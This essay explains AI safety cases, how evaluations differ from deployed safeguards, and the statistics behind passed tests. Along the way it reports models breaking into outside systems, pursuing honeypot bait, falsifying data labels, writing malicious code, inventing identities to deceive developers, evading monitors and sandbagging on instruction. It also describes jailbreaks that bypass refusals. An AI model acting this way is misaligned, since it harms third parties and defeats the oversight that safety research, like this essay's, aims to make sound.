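# Pre-deployment evidence and deployed protection in AI safety arguments

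## Safety cases, evaluations and safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since taken them up. Since about 2024, AI companies and the governments that want to oversee them have been trying to apply the method to large AI models.

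Arguments that an AI system is safe draw on pre-deployment evidence and deployed protection. Pre-deployment evidence is information about the system gathered before release, such as a report that the model failed a hacking test. It includes evaluation results, audits and the findings of red teams, which are groups of people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Deployed protection, also called a safeguard, is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe while the system is in use, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack.

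### Claim, argument, evidence

*Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence. The argument is the reasoning that links the claim to the evidence, with the assumptions and limits stated. The evidence consists of facts such as calculations, test results and operating experience.

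In 2002, for example, European states halved the vertical gap between cruising aircraft, from 2,000 feet to 1,000. The claim was that the risk of mid-air collision from loss of vertical separation would stay below five fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The argument used a mathematical model of collision risk that combined equipment errors in holding height with errors by pilots and controllers. The evidence came from measurements of how well aircraft kept their height and reports of aircraft that had strayed from their assigned level.

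Two years after the change, Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, checked whether the safety case written before it still held. The estimate was between 0.81 and 1.97 fatal accidents per billion hours, well within the target. But Izquierdo warned that states were under-reporting deviations and that the operational data could not support the claim with enough confidence. The three-part structure helps a reviewer find this kind of weakness, where an estimate meets the target but part of the evidence for it is thin.

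Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. When ONR replaced its older guidance, it said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted operators to treat safety cases once more as working documents for running a site safely, rather than produce them mainly to satisfy the regulator.

### Safety cases for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments an AI developer might make into four types:

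- **Inability:** the system lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted access.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause great harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

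They expected developers to move down this list as AI became more powerful. Inability is the simplest case to make while models are weak, but it stops being true as models become more capable.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, described what a safety case might contain for the most advanced general-purpose models, and how companies and regulators could use it to decide whether a model should be released. They added two components to arguments and evidence, namely objectives, which define how safe is safe enough, and scope, the conditions under which the case is valid. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise with a convincing argument.

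Buhl and colleagues sketched an illustrative safety case for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The case uses an inability argument, in which experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities and tests show that the model falls short of them. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the system exceeds that margin, the case expires and the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues did not vouch for the sketch's soundness, even for the models of the time.

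Safety cases spread quickly in AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety cases in engineering, object that AI safety cases focus on release and neglect the rest of a system's life.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Most pre-deployment evidence about AI comes from evaluations, and the word covers three different measurements.

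A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. Those three successes are enough to establish that the model can do the task, even though it failed in the other seven attempts.

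A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then combined the hardest tasks from that evaluation with "honeypots", bait targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, so that an agent could either work on its assigned problem or pursue the bait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the bait in 56% of tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's safeguards monitored these runs but did not block anything, so the figures describe the models' own behavior under test conditions, not how often a break-in would begin or succeed in the protected product.

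A safeguard evaluation tests how well a protection prevents or detects the harm it targets. The same OpenAI announcement describes a simple one, in which testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and counted how often the model still declined to give forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed directly measuring how much trouble a determined attacker would have, which a refusal rate does not show. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the protected system to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer) and plots each attacker's successes against the hours spent. The developer tests account bans separately,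 because red-teamers who kept getting locked out would have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, they keep their accounts, and the developer adds the time they would have lost to bans to their recorded hours.

The developer uses these curves to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up, and from that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the protections in place. The example assumes that a capability evaluation has already shown that the unprotected model can give meaningful help with the harm. The developer therefore can no longer make an inability argument, and the safety case has to rest on the safeguards.

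### The layers of a released product

A user of a commercial AI product interacts with much more than a model. Suppose a user asks for help turning a newly found browser flaw into a working attack.

The first safeguards apply to user accounts. A provider may verify identities, so that a banned user cannot simply open a new account, or may reserve a powerful version for vetted organisations. It may also restrict some users more than others. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

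An input filter then checks the text. This is a type of runtime filter, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs during use and blocks or flags some of them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how classifiers in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5, and the user received either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

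If the request passes, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company or the builder of an application places before the conversation. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own website in September 2026, it found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

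The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. This tendency is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it goes wherever the weights go, while the filters stay on the company's servers.

An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the filter examines the request and answer together, blocks a harmful answer immediately and records the incident. The answer can show that a request is harmful even when the request looks innocent by itself.

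Developers also log and monitor a system's activity. Monitoring means reviewing this activity during or after use so that problems trigger a response. It matters most for agents, which take many actions with software tools before anyone looks at the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring all activity in which the released model uses tools, with classifiers that examine its written reasoning and actions and can halt work that appears unauthorised. However, OpenAI also reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage.

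The last step is the human response, because an alert doesn't reduce harm if nobody receives it. Staff can ban an account, report a serious case to the police or fix the weakness that an attacker used. When OpenAI runs models internally, its monitoring system pages people who can stop the work.

A configuration is the whole system as run, including its weights, system prompt, tools, filters, permissions and settings. Changing any of these changes what a user can get out of the product, even when the model's name stays the same.

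For a capability evaluation, developers usually turn off several layers of protection. They remove or bypass the input and output filters and do not ban the tester's account. Often they also avoid the trained refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, which is trained to answer every request. They keep recording on because the testers need the transcripts.

A model that refuses to plan an attack scores the same zero as a model that can't plan one, and a jailbreak may later remove the refusal. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it found that the helpful-only version fell well below the capability needed to run an online manipulation campaign autonomously. The fully trained model refused the task, so only the helpful-only result is evidence of what the model could do.

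Outside testers of Fable 5 had no such version. The product refused some of their benchmark prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8, so their scores partly reflected the filter or Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the independent evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. In a typical framework, the company promises to add named protections if evaluations show that a model is approaching a named threshold, and to hold back the release if it cannot add them. The details vary widely between companies.

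A framework covers everything a company builds, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues also conclude that a developer can follow its framework fully and still need to explain why the framework's thresholds are the right ones, and that a safety case has to provide this explanation.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published its card for Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three dates before the end of the month. One revision corrected results from a misconfigured health evaluation. Another added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

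System cards present test results alongside descriptions of safeguards, often for different configurations, so readers have to check which configuration produced each result. In Astra's card, for example, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the production safeguards, and says the tests measure only one layer of protection. In June 2026, Anthropic issued a single card for two products built on the same new model. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

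Two mistakes become easy when evidence and protection appear together in this way. One is to treat a passed evaluation as if it would stop harm. A company might cite Astra's clean record on the honeypot test and leave an agent unmonitored on a live network, where the test result would not stop the agent if it attacked something. The other is to treat a working filter as evidence of what the model is like. A customer whose requests for attack code Fable 5 always blocks might conclude that the model cannot write any, although Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted.

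## How evidence about a system differs from protection within it

Evidence changes what people have reason to believe about a system, while protection changes what the system does or how much damage its output can cause. Under the removal test, something counts as protection if removing it from a system in use, with everything else staying the same, would make harm more likely or more severe.

The report of a hacking evaluation is evidence about a model. If someone deletes it the day after the model's release, the next user who asks for attack code gets the same answer they would have got anyway. A filter that screens such requests is protection within the system, and if someone switches it off, some users who would have been refused now receive working code.

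The test should cover only occasions when the harm could occur, because a filter for attack code makes no difference to a user who wants a recipe. If two filters catch the same requests, removing either one changes nothing, and someone might wrongly conclude that neither protects anybody. The test should therefore also cover what would happen if the other filter had failed. "Everything else" also includes the decisions people make. A company that loses a report may make a bad decision next month, but any harm would then come through that decision.

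Feakins and colleagues use aircraft to make a similar distinction when they object to safety cases that focus on release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not because it stayed in the air during tests.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about safety can answer four different questions, and a good answer to one of them leaves the others open.

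| Evidence of | Question | Example: a filter against requests for attack code |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | How much harm could the system do without the protection? | With the filter off, the model completes an attack on a simulated company network |
| A protection's effectiveness | When the protection runs, how well does it prevent the harm? | Red-teamers try to get attack code past the filter |
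| A protection's operation | Does it run where and when it should in actual use? | Server logs show which requests the filter screened last week |
| Outcomes | What harm has happened? | Investigators trace attacks on companies back to users of the product |

A filter that no red-teamer could get past does nothing in a product where an engineer forgot to enable it. A filter that runs on every request may still let most of the harmful ones through.

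A safety case is ultimately about outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that understanding an AI system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments, including how different people use the system and what follows. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which implies that some harms appear only in use. But evidence of outcomes can be inconclusive, because a year without known incidents may mean only that no capable attacker tried, or that nobody traced the damage to its source. Under-reporting weakened Izquierdo's aviation data in the same way.

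ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices (ISO, 2019), keeps some of these questions apart. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that a manufacturer must verify both that it has implemented each risk control and that the control is effective. If the control is a cover that protects patients from electric shock, the manufacturer checks that the device has the cover and that the cover keeps people away from the live parts. A failure of either check leaves patients exposed. The manufacturer then estimates the residual risk again and makes sure that the cover has not created a new danger. According to a longer white paper by BSI, the standard also covers monitoring how effective the controls are.

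Judged by this rule, some common statements about AI cover little. A published refusal rate concerns effectiveness, but the company may have left the tested safeguard out of one of its products. When a company says that classifiers screen all traffic, it is describing implementation, and most harmful requests may still get through. The comparison with devices has limits. A plastic cover keeps its shape for years, but a provider can change a filter in an afternoon, so a check during development goes out of date much sooner for an AI product.

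### The argument from a passed test

Many safety plans move from a test result to a claim about harm in a single step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, found this step in the evaluation process that major AI developers follow. Evaluators give the model proxy tasks in place of dangerous ones. If the model does badly, developers implicitly assume it lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy.

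Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The system passed test E in configuration C.
2. E predicts how the system will behave in real use.
3. The released configuration is C.
4. The released configuration stays that way.

Therefore, harm is unlikely.

Only the first premise reports a test result, and the conclusion does not follow from it alone, because it can be true while the other premises are false. If a chatbot refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, harm may still be likely after release. Real attackers may word their requests in ways the testers never tried. The company may release the chatbot with a web browser and a tool for running code, which the tested version lacked. Or it may release exactly what it tested and replace the filter with a cheaper one a month later.

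The premise that E predicts real use includes several assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart name three: the evaluators have thought of every relevant threat, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the real one, and the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. They think these assumptions might be justifiable for misuse by people, because evaluators with enough expertise can try to match what an attacker knows. They see no way at present to justify them for AI systems that act autonomously, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered.

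Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a measured harm rate can change even when the model stays the same, because it also depends on how the testers tried to elicit harm, how they scored the answers, which threat they had in mind and how they drew their sample.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is probable, not certain, and it covers only the harms E is about. For example, a clean result on a hacking test gives no reassurance about biological weapons.

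Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how easily an argument can omit premises it needs. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It said that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation, and that evaluations on proxy tasks showed Gemini did not have both. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure and its thoughtful, openly published tests, but found problems with almost every premise after the first.

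The reviewers could not tell whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case also did not specify what observation would invalidate it, even though developers have reason to improve situational awareness because it makes a product more useful.

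They also disputed the link between stealth and harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Google DeepMind could answer that the update was an accident and that its case concerned deliberate deception. The example still weakens the claim that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, which Google DeepMind had used to argue that an AI would need exceptional stealth.

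Often no single organisation can establish all four premises. A developer knows what it tested, but a hospital that buys the model configures it, connects it to patient records and decides who may use it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that providers supply evidence of a system's capabilities and known limitations, and that the organisations deploying it be required to justify applying that evidence to their own setting.

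### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

Safety engineers faced a similar mixture well before large AI models existed. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) observed that safety cases commonly mixed two arguments, and proposed writing them separately. These are the safety argument, which covers how the system controls each hazard, and the confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument.

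Everything in the safety argument must have a direct role in the causal chain to the hazard. This requirement is similar to the removal test. A test report can support a claim in the argument or provide context for it, but the claim itself must be about the system.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary insulin pump. For each hazard to the patient, such as dangerously low blood sugar, electric shock or infection, the safety argument includes a claim that the pump's makers have dealt with it. The confidence argument covers doubts such as whether the design document still describes the pump if a patient has altered it. The answer to this doubt is that nobody has reported such tampering, and that the pump's own consistency checks would very probably detect it and raise an alarm. Both points are evidence, but the checks also protect the patient, because without them an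 altered pump might keep delivering the wrong dose with no warning.

Hawkins and colleagues list several reasons why software tests can fail to support a claim, including incomplete test cases, testers who depart from the procedure and testers who accidentally test a different version of the system. The last of these breaks the premise that the released configuration is the tested one. In their scheme, the premises about prediction and configuration would go into the confidence argument, where a reviewer knows to look for them. The safety argument for a chatbot would describe its filters, trained refusals and account bans.

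Hawkins and colleagues call a gap in knowledge an assurance deficit and suggest four ways to address it. Engineers can change the system's design, limit the conditions in which people use it, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. Missing evidence can thus be a reason for extra protection. In their example, engineers add a hardware backup because they cannot practically demonstrate that the software is reliable. An AI developer who cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous skill could likewise add the safeguards that the skill would require. Evidence that a hazard is small can also justify leaving a protection out. People are then safe because the hazard is small, and the evidence itself does not protect them.

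The support for this method is modest. Hawkins and colleagues reported only preliminary experience that it made safety arguments clearer and shorter. They did not show that separating the arguments prevents accidents. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) later argued that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notations or tools. Hawkins was by then concerned about confirmation bias, assurance added after the fact and safety cases written as paperwork, all of which can occur as easily in two separate arguments as in one.

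AI also makes confidence harder to assess. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that outsiders struggle to trust a developer's probability estimates when they are subjective and nobody else can reproduce them.

### Hard cases

A missing capability is awkward to classify as either evidence or protection. A model that cannot write attack code will not give any to a user, whatever the filters do. There is nothing to remove, but the removal test also works in reverse, since giving the model the skill would make harm more likely. A thief who copies the weights without the filters still gets a model that cannot do the task, at least until someone trains it further or gives it better tools.

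ISO 14971 suggests how to treat a capability that a developer has deliberately left out. Under the standard, a manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, for instance by giving a device no sharp edges, then add protective measures such as covers and alarms, and lastly warn users. A developer who removes dangerous biology from the training data is attempting an inherently safe design. Feakins and colleagues doubt that this can work completely, because the training data is too large for developers to remove everything relevant, and they expect developers to need further safeguards.

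The case is different when a model lacks a dangerous capability only because it is not good enough yet. Nobody designed this weakness, and the developer is probably trying to overcome it. Since nothing is operating to prevent harm, it makes more sense to treat the weakness as a fact about the size of the hazard than as a deployed protection. Either way, the evaluation that found the capability missing remains evidence, because deleting its results would not change what the model can do.

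A model's trained tendency to refuse is a protection that works after release. A helpful-only version, which lacks that tendency, answers the same requests. Developers measure refusals before release, and the results, such as the refusal rate that OpenAI measured for Astra, are evidence about the protection.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) borrows a comparison from the sociologist Bruno Latour that fits refusals well. A speed bump puts an engineer's instruction to slow down into concrete, so that it keeps working when the engineer is gone. Training similarly builds people's judgments into a model's weights. Singhal adds that training transforms those judgments and sometimes produces behavior that none of the contributors expected, which makes a refusal less dependable than a speed bump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have bypassed refusal training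 simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

An evaluation can also serve as a release gate, where a bad result stops the launch. The gate protects people, since without the evaluation a dangerous model may reach the public. That protection comes from the rule that a bad result stops the launch and from somebody with the authority to enforce it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an evaluation cannot ensure safety if people disregard its findings.

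A release gate is a protection because it holds back some dangerous models, so over many launches the released ones are safer on average. It is not a deployed protection, because it has no effect once a model is in use. If the evaluation missed a dangerous skill, the gate will not stop a user who discovers it.

A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report ways around its safeguards, runs while the system is in use but produces evidence, so timing alone does not separate evidence from protection. If the company cancelled the bounty, the system would answer the next request just as before. Over several months, however, weaknesses that outsiders would have reported and engineers would have repaired would stay open. The removal test therefore has to specify a period, because a bounty that protects nobody within an hour may protect many people over a year, provided that the company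 acts on the reports. Monitoring works in the same way, with a shorter delay between the alert and the response.

### A category mistake or a missing premise?

Mistaking evidence about a system for protection within it may be a deeper error than leaving out a premise. It may be a "category mistake", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as one type of thing when it belongs to another. In *Descartes' myth*, Ryle (1949) imagines a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes the university is another institution of the same kind, when it is the way those institutions fit together. Ryle used the idea to argue against the view that the mind is a second thing alongside the body.

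A company that lists its protections as "classifiers, account bans and red-teaming" invites a similar mistake. According to Ryle, terms can properly be joined by "and" when they belong to the same category, and he quotes the joke that a woman came home in a flood of tears and a sedan chair. Classifiers and account bans are protections, but red-teaming produces a test report, which should not be counted as a third. The report doesn't block anything, even if the test predicts real use perfectly and the configuration never changes.

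Singhal also argues from a difference in kind, but the distinction is between safety and security. Singhal uses an international standard's definition of safety as freedom from risk that society would not tolerate. Safety in this sense depends on the whole system, including the people who use it. Security means enforcing a policy that its owner writes. Singhal concludes that company frameworks provide security but call it safety, because the developer both draws the boundary and decides whether the model has stayed inside it. Filters and capability thresholds both count as security under this distinction. Singhal accepts that a security measure can lower real risk without establishing that the system is safe.

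There are good reasons not to apply Ryle's term "category mistake" to the claim "Our red-teaming stopped the attack". Philosophers now mostly use the term for sentences like "The number two is blue", which sound odd in a way that ordinary false sentences do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* explains that nobody has found a satisfactory definition, and that philosophers disagree over whether such sentences are even meaningless. Willard Quine dismissed the idea that they are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". The red-teaming claim does not sound odd in this way. It is an intelligible claim about causes that is usually false, but loosely true if the red team found the weakness and engineers repaired it in time.

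Inferring low risk from a passed test fits Ryle's idea even less well, because further premises can make the inference reasonable. A developer who shows that the test predicts real use, and that people are using the tested configuration, has given a good reason to expect little harm. No further premise would help Ryle's visitor find the university among the colleges. Kaur also treats evaluations as informative, and argues that the useful question is which propositions they establish.

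The two readings fit different statements. "The model passed, so harm is unlikely" is an ordinary argument with missing premises, which a reviewer should ask for. "Evaluation is one of our layers of protection" wrongly counts evidence as protection, and a reviewer should remove evaluation from the list of layers. Ryle's idea of a category mistake describes this second error well, even if the sentence is false rather than meaningless.

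Developers can reply that they know the difference and are only using shorthand, and there is good evidence that they do know it. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company develops safeguards and then assesses their robustness through testing and research into threats. OpenAI's caveat about the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card shows the same awareness.

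But people who know a distinction can still fail to apply it. Ryle thought that the most interesting category mistakes came from people who use the concepts competently in familiar situations but go wrong in abstract thinking. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, an essay on Ryle's book, describes his targets as errors that few people escape, though everybody can scoff at them once someone points them out. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of such a mistake in AI development, where benchmark scores can become the actual justification for deployment even though they hold only for a narrow test setting.

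A shortened statement is harmless when the listener can fill in what was left out. When an engineer tells a teammate "it passed", the teammate knows which version they tested and what is about to go live. Outsiders usually lack that context. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on it, with some clarification from the company, and still could not tell exactly which system it covered or whether it had played any part in the decision to release Gemini 2.5.

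## What a passed evaluation can support

Even when a reader knows exactly which system a developer tested, a test that finds no failures supports only a limited claim about how often that system fails. The strength of that claim depends largely on the number of trials, and a reader can calculate it by hand.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose testers send a chatbot n requests and it handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run very unlikely, so the result counts against high rates. Statisticians usually discard any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

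(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the released service handles 100 million comparable requests a day, the test result is compatible with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million clean trials, equal to three days of the service's traffic. Typical evaluation sets contain only hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

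Small tests can miss behavior that larger ones find. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. OpenAI reports that the model did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 500 runs would have had about a 43% chance of finding no falsified labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Apollo found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about one in 6,700 runs.

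The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the requests the system will receive in use, and that the grader catches every failure. Dependence between trials is easy to miss. If testers write 100 prompts and reword each one 100 times, they appear to have 10,000 trials. But if rewording rarely changes the outcome, they have closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%.

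An adaptive attacker also breaks the assumption about real use. The attacker looks for the system's weak points by reading each refusal, changing the wording and trying again. Once a prompt works, the attacker reuses it and may share it with others. The requests that arrive after release therefore depend on where the system fails, so no sample collected beforehand can represent them. An attacker who has found a weakness can trigger it in every request, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in ten million requests.

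Measurements that allow repeated attempts show part of this effect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model read while working. The security company Gray Swan used a different set of attacks, allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. Because the attack sets differ, only part of the gap comes from the retries, but the second figure is more relevant to a customer facing persistent attackers.

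A modest change in the situation can also change a model's behaviour, even without an attacker. Astra never attacked the bait in OpenAI's honeypot test, but it did attack targets in a related AISI test, which simulated a hard cybersecurity exercise where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by contributing malicious code to an open-source project or inventing identities to deceive its developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

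*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the limits of testing software against requirements like the one for critical flight software, which allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate watches a program run for t hours without failing, the probability that it survives another s hours is t/(t + s). Even a one-half chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raises the reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not nearly enough to meet such requirements.

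The same problem affects AI safety cases with very low risk targets. Buhl and colleagues' sketch limits the risk of a catastrophe to one in ten million per year. An operating record alone could support that limit only after 30 million years without a catastrophe, so the sketch relies on an inability argument instead.

### The inability argument, premise by premise

If a model cannot carry out an attack, it doesn't matter how many times people ask it to. An inability argument therefore seems to avoid the counting problem, but it depends on several other premises. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for cyberattacks.

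Goemans and colleagues' template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer promises to monitor for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Even an argument about what a model can't do therefore depends partly on deployed protection. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm may occur before the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

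For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each naming an attacker, a method and a target. In the example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks people find hard are also hard for models, but a model may fail at a simple task and still succeed at a difficult one.

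Evaluators then use proxy tasks in place of the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The claim is that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Evaluators set the pass mark by measuring how people at both levels score with only an internet search to help them. However, volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals, and evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to choose tasks that the model fails.

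The next premise is that the testers got the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, add software that lets it work through a task in steps, and train it further on examples of success (fine-tuning). They stop when further effort brings little improvement and no avoidable failures remain. How hard they must work depends on the risk model, since a novice will get less out of a model than a well-funded state will.

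A low score may also come from sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models were very unlikely to be capable of this. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers told it to. Developers can therefore no longer dismiss sandbagging on the grounds that models lack the skill, though the finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. Fine-tuning offers some protection, because training on successful solutions should make it harder for a model to hide what it can do, unless the examples are poor.

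The number of trials matters here too. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% per attempt, by the exact version of the calculation above. At that rate, an attacker who can make a hundred attempts would very probably succeed.

The last premise is that the developer sets the pass mark far enough below the dangerous level that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not cause the harm. This margin has to cover whatever the evaluators missed. For example, Goemans and colleagues mention that a state may have a private database of software weaknesses that would make much better fine-tuning data than anything the evaluators own.

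### When the argument expires

An inability argument can stop holding even if the model's weights stay the same. Somebody may find a better way to prompt the model, connect it to new tools or fine-tune it for attacks. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so Goemans and colleagues say that such a release needs a safety case that covers a longer period.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) makes an inability claim of this sort. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could find weaknesses and parts of attacks but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets. The claim held up in a later AISI test, published in December, in which Sol failed every attempt to take over the institute's hardest simulated network. But the institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts, changes that a safety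 margin has to allow for.

The margin between a model's capabilities and dangerous ones shrinks quickly as new models appear. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete on its own by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's estimates that this length doubles every eight months (made in November 2025) and every 4.7 months (made in February 2026). Newer models then surpassed the projections. If a developer's current model manages tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones, its successors would close that gap in 16 months at the slower rate and in a little over nine months at the faster rate.

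A claim that a model cannot do something also depends on what the testers tried. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Within months, AISI's December results showed the same model taking over a network that the institute had deliberately secured. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because AISI had left some defences off and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But AISI's results show that Irregular's finding was not a general limit on Astra.

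### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. A model might stay within every boundary during a test because it recognizes the test, then cross the same boundaries in ordinary work. More trials would not reveal the difference, since the model would recognize each of them as a test too.

Developers measure evaluation awareness mainly by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives a minimum estimate, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

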